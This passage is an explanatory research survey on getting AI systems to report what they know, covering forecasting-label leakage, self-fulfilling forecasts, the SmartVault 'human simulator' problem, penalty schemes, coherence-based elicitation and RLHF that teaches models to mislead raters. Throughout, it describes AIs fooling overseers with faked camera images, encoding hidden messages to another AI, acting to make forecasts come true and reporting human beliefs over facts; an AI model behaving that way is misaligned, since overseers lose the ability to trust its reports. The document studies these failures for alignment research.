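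### When the question gives away the answer

Using past events saves time but risks *leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a question can leak its own answer. Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a developer includes this question in a 2025 test of resolved questions, the answer must be "no", because she could not have turned 100 before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another gave away their answers in a similar way.

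Questions written from news articles can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. "Will a body be found inside a trash can on this block of this street in early November?" is so specific that the writer presumably knew one had been found. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one set of four-option questions written from news articles, without giving it any news. It chose correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

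Search engines can also leak later information. Web pages change without changing their dates, and search engines use later data to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although that date had no special connection with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A model's stated cutoff date can also be unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a November 2023 meeting when its instructions gave a later cutoff.

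Leakage inflates test scores and also distorts training. The labels are true, but they reward the model for working out what the question writer already knew, which doesn't help it predict outcomes that nobody knows yet. Chandak and colleagues found the text of the answer in more than 40% of the questions they selected, and they rewrote or discarded those questions. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting, but training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more than training on 30,000 questions with only the leaks removed.

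Events are also connected, which makes it hard to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a hidden coin that sets the chance of heads on every later flip at either two thirds or one third. An honest forecaster who doesn't know which says 50% for every flip. A gambler bets that it is two thirds and always says 67%. The gambler scores worse on average, but beats the honest forecaster whenever the bet is right. If half of the gamblers bet one way and half the other, the winner over a long enough series is nearly always a gambler. A developer who tests many models on one year's events and keeps the best may therefore select for overconfidence, even with a proper score. Testing over several separate periods reduces this risk.

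### The person who rules on the outcome

A label from the future still has to come from somewhere, and often a person decides what happened. Let *a* be the chance that this resolver says "yes" if the fact is true, and *b* the chance of a "yes" if it is false. If the AI gives the fact a probability of *p*, its best report is

*r* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If a fact is 90% likely to be true, and the resolver confirms it half the time when it is true and never when it is false, a forecaster minimizes the expected Brier score by reporting 45%. That score is about 0.25, compared with 0.45 for reporting 90%. The scoring rule is still proper, but it elicits the forecaster's real probability that the resolver will confirm the fact, rather than that the fact is true.

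Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for questions that an AI with a search engine resolves automatically. Even if the errors are random, flipping 5% of the labels lowers the best report for a fact that is 99% likely from 99% to about 94%. As with labellers' mistakes, errors that a model can predict do more harm than random ones.

A large dispute on Polymarket in 2025 shows how much a ruling can matter. The question was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, "yes" would win if he was photographed or filmed in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that appeared to be the same fabric but were cut less traditionally than a classic Western suit.

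Polymarket's disputes go to UMA, an outside system whose users stake cryptocurrency and vote to settle them. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* says this question first resolved as "yes", then flipped after nine days and several disputes. In the 4 July dispute, "No Suit" got 93.25% of the vote and "Yes" 5.44%, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The final ruling, on 8 July, was "No". Total trading had reached $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days, after the market should have settled.

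Everyone could see what Zelenskyy was wearing, but it was uncertain how UMA's voters would apply the word "suit". Despite the public argument, "yes" shares never rose above 20 cents in the final period, which Polymarket Guide attributes to traders who followed UMA's earlier rulings. Even a trader convinced that the outfit was a suit had good reason to bet on "no". A model trained on this label would likewise score better by learning how UMA's voters decide than by learning what counts as a suit.

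Tim Craig of DL News reported that a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved as "yes" in March 2025, although the countries had no official agreement. He also reported UMA's argument that voters have a strong incentive to follow the rules because they want the system to last. That may keep most rulings sensible, but voters still have an incentive to choose the answer they expect other voters to accept.

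A designer can reduce the problem by writing precise criteria, or by asking about the fact and the ruling separately. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe, explicitly has the model estimate the probability that the market "will resolve YES", so an honest answer predicts the ruling, as with the jury's verdict. A designer who knows *a* and *b* can also reverse the formula, converting a report of 45% to 0.45/0.5, or 90%. But the rates must be right for the particular question, and an average over past disputes may be a poor estimate for an unusual one.

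Sensors have the same effect as fallible resolvers. Suppose the vault's camera is used to settle the question "Will the diamond be on the pedestal tomorrow?" The predictor gives the diamond a 2% chance of being there but a 99% chance of appearing on camera, because it expects the video to be looped. The report that scores best is then 99%, and training on thousands of such outcomes produces a very good forecaster of camera images.

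Opening the vault next month would correct this. Waiting helps to the extent that the later check catches fakes that would go undetected today. The jeweller's examination exposes a taped photograph but perhaps not an excellent replica. Here too, a search for plans that get good reports may favour fakes that survive the examination.

### Answers that change the outcome

A proper scoring rule assumes that the answer doesn't affect the event. If an AI announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. For example, if the AI publishes a probability of *r*, the chance of failure might become 0.1 + 0.8*r*.

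| Published probability | Resulting chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A forecast of 50% is the only one that matches the probability it produces, yet it gets the worst score. An AI trained on these scores would do better by saying 0% or 100%, because either answer makes the outcome easier to predict. Both answers score equally well, but one of them makes the bank fail nine times out of ten.

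Stuart Armstrong proposed scoring only answers that nobody has read. A random process erases a small share of the answers before anyone sees them, and the AI can't tell in advance which ones. Because only the erased answers are scored, the AI gives its best estimate for the case where nobody reads its answer. People can read and use the answers that aren't erased.

One drawback of this method is that 10,000 questions yield only 100 labels if the process erases 1% of answers. Another is that the published answer applies to a world in which nobody has read it. If the bank would have a 20% chance of failing without an announcement, the AI answers 20%, and publishing that answer raises the chance to 26% by the formula above. For a warning, this may be the answer people want, because they learn from it what will happen if they do nothing.

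Erasing answers also doesn't help if the AI can affect the event in some other way, such as by trading the bank's shares. An AI that reports its real estimate has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible, so the AI has a reason to remove the uncertainty. Armstrong's formula gives a reward of 2*r* − *r*² if the event happens and −*r*² if it doesn't. For an AI that can only answer, this also makes the real estimate the best report. But the expected reward is then *p*², so an AI that could act would try to make the event happen.

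Training on past events avoids the problem, just as training on stored labels does. A system that learns from live questions has to hide its forecasts from the people involved until the events resolve.

### Long delays

An answer to "Will this repair keep the vault dry for ten years?" can be scored only after ten years, when nobody will be using the model. Developers therefore train mostly on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Paleka and colleagues point out that the usable period is getting shorter, because new models come out more often and their training data end closer to their release. They also warn that success over short periods may not predict success over long ones.

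Some evidence suggests that human forecasting skill lasts over longer horizons. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. But someone can still check a 300-day forecast against the outcome.

### Questions that never resolve

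Many of the questions that matter most for safety never resolve, either because no event would settle them or because they concern a plan that people reject. A developer who trains on resolved questions has to hope that the skill carries over to these. The best direct evidence on this comes from Chandak and colleagues. After training on news events, their model was also better calibrated on general-knowledge, science and reasoning questions unrelated to forecasting. Its probabilities for events up to 2028 also contradicted each other less, improving by 44% on one measure of consistency and 19% on another.

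This shows that a model can learn to judge its own uncertainty beyond news. But the science questions have known answers, which let the researchers measure calibration. Consistency is weaker evidence still, since a model that predicted a sensible human's opinions would also be fairly consistent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that nobody has tested whether this model's skill transfers to trading with real money or to expert tournaments.

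Forecasters' records on resolved questions may not show whom to trust on the rest. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, some for many decades ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This record therefore gives no reason to prefer one group over the other where they disagree about the distant future.

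The alternative is to score unresolved questions by agreement with other forecasters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) does this with the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, treating the current price as the correct probability. A price is available immediately and is less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome. But if the real chance is 70% and traders put it at 40%, the model scores best by answering 40%. This training directly rewards a human simulator, so it is safe only where the traders are right.

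A more careful method, *peer prediction*, uses one forecaster's answer to predict another's and scores that prediction. Suppose two AIs inspect the vault separately, each is right 80% of the time, and there is a 50% chance of a theft. If one finds that the diamond is gone, there is a 68% chance that the other does too. The scorer therefore treats "gone" as a 68% forecast that the other AI will say "gone", and "safe" as a 32% forecast. As long as the other AI is honest, an honest answer has a better expected Brier score (about 0.22) than a false one (about 0.35; lower is better), even if nobody ever opens the vault.

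Honest reporting no longer earns the highest score if the AIs have something easier to agree on. If both report what the camera shows and ignore their own findings, they always agree, and each scores about 0.10. That is higher than two honest AIs would score, and a faked image doesn't change it. Any shared appearance or common human opinion could play the same role, and training would favour whichever one the AIs matched most reliably.

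If a question is expensive to settle, such as what is inside a vault that is very expensive to open, a designer can use random audits. The AI answers every question, and the designer fully investigates a random one in a hundred, which makes outcome labels affordable. Because the AI can't tell which answers will be scored, its best policy is to give its real estimate every time, provided the investigations get the facts right. Audits don't help with questions that no investigation can settle, such as whether rain fell on a certain field in 1206.

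## Adding penalties and consistency requirements to training

When no later event will settle a question, the designer has only the labels that people can give, and both the human simulator and the direct translator may fit them. The designer can still influence which one training finds, by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

*L*(θ) + λ*R*(θ)

Here θ stands for the answerer's internal numbers, *L* measures how far its answers are from the labels, *R* is the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two answerers match every label, *L* is the same for both, and the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total however small λ is. If the labels contain predictable mistakes, the penalty has to outweigh them. In the earlier example, where the translator missed 2% of the labels and the simulator none, the translator's penalty would have to be lower by more than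 0.02/λ. (One of the theorems of Friedl and colleagues assumes training that is indifferent between the two answerers. A suitable penalty would remove the indifference.)

Christiano and colleagues looked for such a penalty in their report on the SmartVault, assuming that the labels contained no mistakes. They rejected a penalty if they could describe one conceivable predictor for which the penalty would favour the human simulator. Their counterexamples therefore show that a penalty can fail, but not how often it would fail with real models.

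### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain the labeller's whole model of the world and a way of reasoning with it, whereas a direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's variables. Penalizing complexity might therefore favour the translator, and common training techniques such as early stopping already penalize it to some extent.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. Suppose the human simulator has a complexity of 50 units. The translator's complexity depends on the predictor, but the simulator's stays at 50 because it uses only the predicted video.

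| Predictor | Human simulator | Direct translator | Penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 20 | the translator |
| Large | 50 | 80 | the simulator |

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the growth by asking how many people are in a room. The translation is short if the predictor represents solid objects, longer if it represents molecules, longer again for atoms, and longer still for physical fields. Training a separate answerer for each narrow type of question makes the translation shorter, since each translator needs only a few concepts, while a simulator needs the whole human model to answer even one question. But the translation's length still has no obvious upper limit, so the problem returns when the predictor is large enough.

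Several entrants in a 2022 contest suggested a way round this. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for getting an AI to report what it knows and awarded $274,000 for the best, according to its *ELK prize results*. The entrants proposed training a series of gradually larger predictors and penalizing only the change from one answerer to the next. If the translator's full penalty would grow from 20 to 80 in ten equal steps, the penalty for each update is 6, compared with about 50 for switching to a simulator. The centre connects this with a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

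The centre replied that a predictor may acquire a second, unrelated method of prediction. At first the new method might contribute little to its predictions, but translating it would still require a complete new set of rules. If adding those rules all at once increases the penalty by 60 units, and adding a simulator increases it by only 50, training will favour the simulator. The resulting answerer would answer honestly about what the predictor had worked out by the old method and simulate human answers about the rest.

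### Computation time and late information

Training could also penalize computation. A simulator has to reason through the labeller's model for every question, whereas a translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached. A larger predictor has also done more reasoning for the translator to reuse.

Penalizing computing time fails if the training questions are easy for a person to reason about. The simulator's computing time is then fixed, while a translator may have to consult many of the predictor's, say, ten trillion variables. Adding hard questions helps only if the translator can answer them, and neither the translator nor the simulator could decode an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues still found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones, because they couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would make translation sufficiently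 faster than simulation.

Another proposal was to penalize answerers that use information from late in the predictor's computation. This would penalize an answerer that simulates a human, because it needs the predicted video, which the predictor produces last. The penalty counts the computation needed to produce every variable the answerer reads, plus the answerer's own computation. If the answerer's own computation weren't counted, it could avoid the penalty by reading only the earliest variables and redoing the predictor's reasoning itself.

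Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has left. A translator can output "stolen" once the predictor has inferred the theft, but a simulator needs the rest of the video, because what a viewer will believe depends on whether the screen rips.

But sometimes the predictor works out what the viewer will believe before it works out what will happen to the diamond. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera so well that a theft would never show, and will steal the diamond only if he is sure of this. If the predictor works out the tampering at step 30 and the theft at step 60, an honest answerer needs 60 steps. A worse answerer could stop as soon as it is clear either that the diamond will stay or that the viewer will think so, and would answer "safe" after 30. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, the penalty rewards it.

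### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a different predictor. A human simulator reads only the video, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing the logarithm of the number of predictors with which an answerer works well.

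A simulator can avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers if that predictor is the wrong one. The invented figures below add this penalty to the complexity penalty for the large predictor and count the check as 10 units.

| Answerer | Complexity | Penalty for working with many predictors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 80 | 5 | 85 |
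| Human simulator | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Human simulator with a check | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The check adds little to the simulator's total only if the predictor has a short description. A predictor that simulates physics might have one, since it could have an enormous number of variables that all follow the same few laws. If the predictor's shortest description took 40 units, the simulator with a check would total 90, and the translator would have the lowest total. Christiano and colleagues think this penalty is promising where the predictor is much more complex than the answerer, which seems to be the usual case.

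### Consistency between answers

The penalties so far apply to one answerer's structure or speed. People could also compare its answers across many situations. For example, two plans might have nearly the same actions and videos, but one involves obvious tampering and the other involves tampering that nobody could see. A human simulator reports tampering only in the first, which might make people suspicious. It treats each case separately, so nothing makes its answers consistent.

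The reply is that training would then favour an answerer that gives whatever answers look consistent to the people checking. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth, and in practice people also rely on judgments of simplicity to choose between consistent stories. The strategy might also take little computation, since the amount it needs depends mostly on what people can notice and not on how large the predictor is. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive, and think that with some check, translation may need much less computation than the strategy does.

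A prizewinning proposal applied a similar idea to gradual changes. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in one second, then halves the time at each further attempt. By the tenth attempt, raising the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and falls between two frames of the video. A translator gives almost the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a simulator jumps from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalize such jumps between situations that the predictor represents in nearly the same way.

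The Alignment Research Center replied that similar internal states need not represent similar situations. If a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what that state represents. An honest answerer would then also have to change its answers sharply in response to a small change in the predictor's state.

### Rewarding answers for their information

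Since a human simulator answers identically whenever the videos are identical, some entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state.

An answerer can earn this reward by using that state as a *random seed*, a number that determines a series of arbitrary choices. It works out which situations a viewer of the video would consider possible and uses the seed to pick one. In the earlier example, the viewer considered 991 plans possible, one of them a hidden theft. This answerer would say "gone" about once in 991 times, whether or not the video was fake.

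Other entrants required the answers to be useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal variables. Random answers would be hard for the second AI to use, but it could share a code with the answerer. The choice between "yes" and "it's still there" can carry information, as can arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. Limiting the answerer to yes or no and requiring consistency removes the simplest codes, but the answerer could still encode information in answers about facts that nothing else constrains, such as events on the far side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions would stop that, but the answer to whether someone has tampered with a camera is also unconstrained if the viewer can't tell. The centre regarded this last possibility as a more pessimistic assumption than the others, so it gave these proposals prizes.

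Abram Demski proposed making the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the answer "safe" into "gone", rerunning the later computation, and checking whether the other answers change sensibly. The centre's counterexample is an answerer that normally simulates a viewer but also monitors one part of the state. If that part contains a message meaning "suppose the diamond were gone", the answerer simulates a viewer answering a hypothetical question. Writing that message is likely to be the smallest change that works, so the developer would see sensible answers without having changed anything about the predicted diamond.

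Nearly all of the centre's replies assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating. If that is false for a particular model, a plain complexity or speed penalty might be enough. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works however the predictor reasons, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Making honest answers pay for their complexity

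In 2021 Christiano proposed another way to overcome the added complexity of translation. An AI that already predicts people needs far fewer extra rules to simulate a labeller than to translate its own knowledge into answers. In Christiano's illustration, simulation takes 1,000 bits and translation takes 10,000, on top of *N* bits for the model of the world.

However, the translation rules and the model of people overlap. Someone who knows what words mean, and knows that people usually use them correctly, can predict a lot about how people will answer questions. Christiano proposed learning the meanings first and using them to describe people in fewer bits.

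1. Give the AI two outputs, one for the honest answer and one for the answer a person would give. Specify the rules for both and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the other half, but allow only versions in which the two outputs agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions passes, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and this half takes *N*/2 − 10,000.
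3. Add the two halves. The total is *N* + 1,000 bits, the same as for the human simulator alone.

This removes the simulator's advantage but doesn't favour honesty, so Christiano added a second labelling process. The *simple process* asks a person, while the *complex process* also uses recordings, many people's answers and AI assistance to find cases where the simple process was wrong. The agreement condition uses only questions that the simple process gets right, but the AI's first output must also match the corrected labels.

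An AI whose first output simulates the simple process no longer fits. The rivals simulate the complex process, which Christiano assumed would take 2,000 bits to specify.

| First output | Second output | Bits for both rules | Bits saved by agreement | Net cost beyond *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Complex process | Simple process | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | over 1,000 |
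| Complex process | Complex process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Complex process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The honest version now needs the fewest bits of any that fits. But this holds only if the complex process is harder to simulate than the simple one, and if the two agree so often that requiring agreement saves few bits. Christiano called these assumptions somewhat heroic and didn't expect the details to survive.

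### Problems with the two-stage proposal

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after further work with Christiano, looked for dishonest models that training would penalize less and found several problems.

The calculation assumes that the designer can remove the description of people from the world model without making the total longer. This may be false if the two parts share a lot of information, and the follow-up offers no satisfactory solution.

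A dishonest model can also use conditions to save bits. For instance, it can leave its whole world model to the second stage and require that the world model be logically consistent. An honest model can add the same requirement, but the savings may overlap with those from requiring agreement. Suppose consistency saves 8,000 bits and agreement saves 10,000, with 3,000 bits in common. The honest model then saves 15,000 bits, only 7,000 more than the dishonest model. This is less than the 10,000 bits it needs for translation.

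If the condition applies only to the training questions, a dishonest model can get information about the training data from the condition itself. The follow-up tries to fix this by requiring agreement on all possible questions that people *should* understand. This requires specifying which questions those are. The obvious test is whether the people in the model do understand a question, but a model can then describe people who understand nothing, so that the two outputs never have to agree. The follow-up calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to the approach.

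A milder version alters only part of human behaviour. It is hard to specify how people would answer questions after living for a million years, so a model can avoid doing so by describing people who would never choose to live that long. The training data wouldn't reveal the change, because nobody in the data is a million years old.

### Replacing labels with coherence

Researchers have tested one kind of consistency requirement on real language models. They search for a set of labels that are consistent with each other according to the model, instead of training on human labels.

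Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method *internal coherence maximization*. They use a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training on human instructions or ratings. They score a set of labels *D* by

*U*(*D*) = α Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − *I*(*D*).

The sum is high if the model can predict each label *y*ᵢ for its question *x*ᵢ from the other labeled questions. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and α balances the two parts. Without *I*(*D*), giving every question the same label could score well.

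The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps those that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
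|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The blog task is the most relevant, because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right on only 60% of the test pairs, judged against the gender the bloggers had stated. A model that had learned to predict the annotators' verdicts would have done much worse than 80%. This is good evidence that coherence can recover a fact that the available labellers can't see. But the task is a fairly easy case for the method, because the annotators were right on just 53.8% of the training pairs, and verdicts so close to chance may not follow any pattern that a model could learn instead of the truth.

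Wen and colleagues also constructed a task on which the method should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model's accuracy was no higher than chance. The method can find only concepts that are already *salient* to the model, meaning they stand out in how it represents the examples.

They then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with the company's human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model graded the responses, so the scores reflect that model's judgments, which may differ from what is true.

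### Where the information comes from

No human labels any of the examples, so the information must already be in the pretrained model. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) show that maximizing a closely related kind of coherence is equivalent to penalizing description length, the number of bits needed to specify the answers given the pretrained model's predictions.

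Suppose the model gives the first of four labels a probability of 50%, and the next three, each predicted from those before it, 90%, 95% and 95%. Specifying all four labels takes about 1.3 bits. A less coherent set, with probabilities of 50%, 10%, 50% and 10%, takes about 8.6 bits. The coherent set is simpler for this model, though it might not be for another.

Coherence is therefore a complexity penalty, with complexity measured by the pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this type, the one whose expectations most closely match the process that generates the correct answers has the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy. But a pretrained model has learned mainly from what people wrote. If it predicts people's opinions about a subject better than the facts, the opinions may have the shorter description.

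In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) in effect tested this by deliberately looking for opinions. They used the method of Wen and colleagues to infer how particular groups, such as US Democrats or the people of a given country, would answer surveys. They then gave a model the inferred answers as examples and asked it to predict each group's answers to other questions.

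| Survey | Accuracy with inferred answers | Accuracy with the group's real answers |
|---|---|---|
| US political and social questions (OpinionQA) | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Questions from many countries (GlobalOpinionQA) | 71.7% | 71.2% |

When Mahbub and colleagues replaced the inferred answers with equally accurate but less coherent ones, accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys. The method gave no significant improvement for political independents, Nigeria or Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. But on the whole, a group's opinions predict each other well enough for the method to infer them.

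A check for coherence can catch two answers that contradict each other, at least one of which must be wrong, but it can't show that answers are about facts rather than about what people believe. A human simulator in the SmartVault that calls every perfect fake "safe" doesn't contradict itself, because all its answers follow from the rule that the diamond is wherever the camera shows it. Wen and colleagues' test for contradictions would accept these answers, and each would be easy to predict from other labels that follow the same rule.

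### Finding the wrong feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how often methods without labels pick up something other than the truth. They replaced Wen and colleagues' full search with a method that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples, reads its own labels, and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate. They also tested several kinds of probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. Some were trained without labels, and one was trained on correct labels for an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, and then tested on harder questions.

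In one experiment, the model compared a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution instead changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense of the verbs changed it by less than 2. The professor's opinion was probably more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar. The methods partly reported a person's verdict instead of the correct solution, which is close to the failure that worries designers.

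Another experiment used LIAR, a collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each statement was factually correct. Almost every method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions combined many probes, each reading a different pattern in the activations. When the question was about political leaning, the labels from every method matched leaning better than accuracy. Most methods seem to have found political leaning whichever question the researchers asked.

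The probe trained on number comparisons is a small version of the naive strategy of labelling only what people can check. It also confused political leaning with accuracy on LIAR, but it did better than the other methods at recognising malicious sequences of computer commands when at least 99% of the unlabelled examples were safe. Canavan and colleagues measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On a model with 8 billion parameters, it scored only 0.67. Training on easy questions can therefore carry over to a very different task, but the result depended heavily on the model.

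The methods were also poor at separating facts from values. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give strong verdicts on the mathematics and stay close to neutral on the politics. The researchers scored the methods on a scale where 50% means equally strong verdicts on both and 100% means strong verdicts on the mathematics alone. No method without labels for the task reached 60%, even though some judged the mathematics well.

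Combining several probes, or adding the easy labels to an unsupervised method, sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct labels for every test. A developer might use the same methods to look for crimes by AI systems that people would fail to notice. The developer would then have no correct labels to compare against, and a method that had found some other feature could still produce coherent labels.

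## Testing answers where the labeller is wrong and the truth is known

A human simulator can give coherent answers that fit every label. To detect one, a developer needs questions that the labeller would get wrong and someone else who knows the right answers.

### Scoring conflict questions separately

A *conflict question* is one that the labeller gets wrong and the tester can answer correctly. The test has four steps.

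1. The tester collects questions on which she has better evidence than the labeller. She may have staged a theft herself, or she may give the labeller three minutes with a document that she has studied for a day.
2. The labeller answers the questions, and the tester sets aside the ones the labeller gets wrong.
3. The developer keeps these questions, and others that involve the same kind of mistake, out of the training data.
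4. After training, the tester asks the model the conflict questions along with ordinary ones, and scores the two groups separately.

Suppose the test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and the labeller misjudges 100 of them.

| | Ordinary questions right | Conflict questions right | All questions right | Agreement with the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 84% | 96% |
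| Model B | 340 of 400 | 80 of 100 | 84% | 72% |

Both models score 84%, but Model A repeats 80 of the labeller's 100 mistakes, much as a human simulator would. Model B makes mistakes at a similar rate whether the labeller was right (15%) or wrong (20%), as a direct translator with a mediocre predictor would, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who could score the models only against the labeller's verdicts would choose Model A. If half the questions in actual use were conflict questions, Model A would answer 60% of all questions correctly and Model B 82.5%.

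Some of the labeller's mistakes may be slips that she wouldn't repeat. If 40 of the 100 were slips, a perfect simulator of her usual judgment would answer those 40 correctly and seem partly honest. Researchers can find and remove most of these questions by asking her again or by asking several similar people.

The model may also not know the answers. Ignorance alone can't explain Model A's result, because guessing would give about 50 right answers out of 100 instead of 20. But whatever misleads the labeller might mislead the model too, just as the predictor mistakes the replica for the diamond. The tester therefore needs separate evidence that the model has the information. If the model correctly predicts that the scale under the pedestal will show no weight, but answers that the diamond is safe, it probably isn't reporting what it has worked out.

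It is important to keep questions similar to the test questions out of training because a model can learn exceptions. If it is trained on corrected labels for videos with glare, it might learn to allow for glare but still treat every faked image as real. The test is more informative when it includes kinds of labeller mistakes that were never corrected in the training data.

### Questions about French

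In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano (2021) proposed running experiments like this on existing language models. His example is a model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations between them. Developers train it to answer English questions about French sentences, but only on grammar and the meanings of words, which they can look up. They then ask about tone, such as whether the writer seems angry or sad. The model presumably knows something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. Bilingual speakers, who know more than the labellers, grade the answers.

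Christiano guessed that training on the first two subjects wouldn't be enough. He thought training was more likely to work if developers also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who knows no French can see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about how the writer feels. Rewarding plausibility would leave models that either answer truthfully or make up plausible answers. Even so, he put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50% at most.

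In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a critic put the chance of a negative result above 80%, arguing that completely honest answers would pass the plausibility checks, but so would coherent answers with any proportion of errors. Christiano replied that staying coherent under many checks takes a lot of work and requires understanding what the words mean to people, so telling the truth might be the easiest way to pass. They agreed that a negative result would count against relying on models to extend honesty to new questions by themselves, but not against helping people to supervise more questions.

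Christiano also explained why the results could mislead. He expected ordinary learning failures to appear well before models began telling people what they wanted to hear, so a bad score on tone wouldn't prove that the model simulates its labellers. A good score might be too easy to get, because the internet contains many honest explanations of French and few elaborate false ones. He suggested also testing a model that plays a game such as StarCraft and has never read any commentary on it.

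### Raters with three or ten minutes

A tester can produce conflict questions by limiting the labeller's time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this to study reinforcement learning from human feedback. (This paper predates the work on coherence by Wen, Ankner and colleagues.) They used two tasks where they had better answers than the raters did:

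- **QuALITY** consists of questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five readers without a time limit had settled the correct answers. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and the raters had three minutes to decide which was right.
- **APPS** consists of programming problems, each with about 34 tests that a correct program must pass. The raters had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on tests of their own.

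Thirty-five raters judged answers for the reading task, and 10 computer science or engineering students judged answers for the programming task. They judged answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning, which used an automatic score in place of human approval. For reading, the researchers tried one score learned from people's ratings of similar arguments and another learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the score was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple cases.

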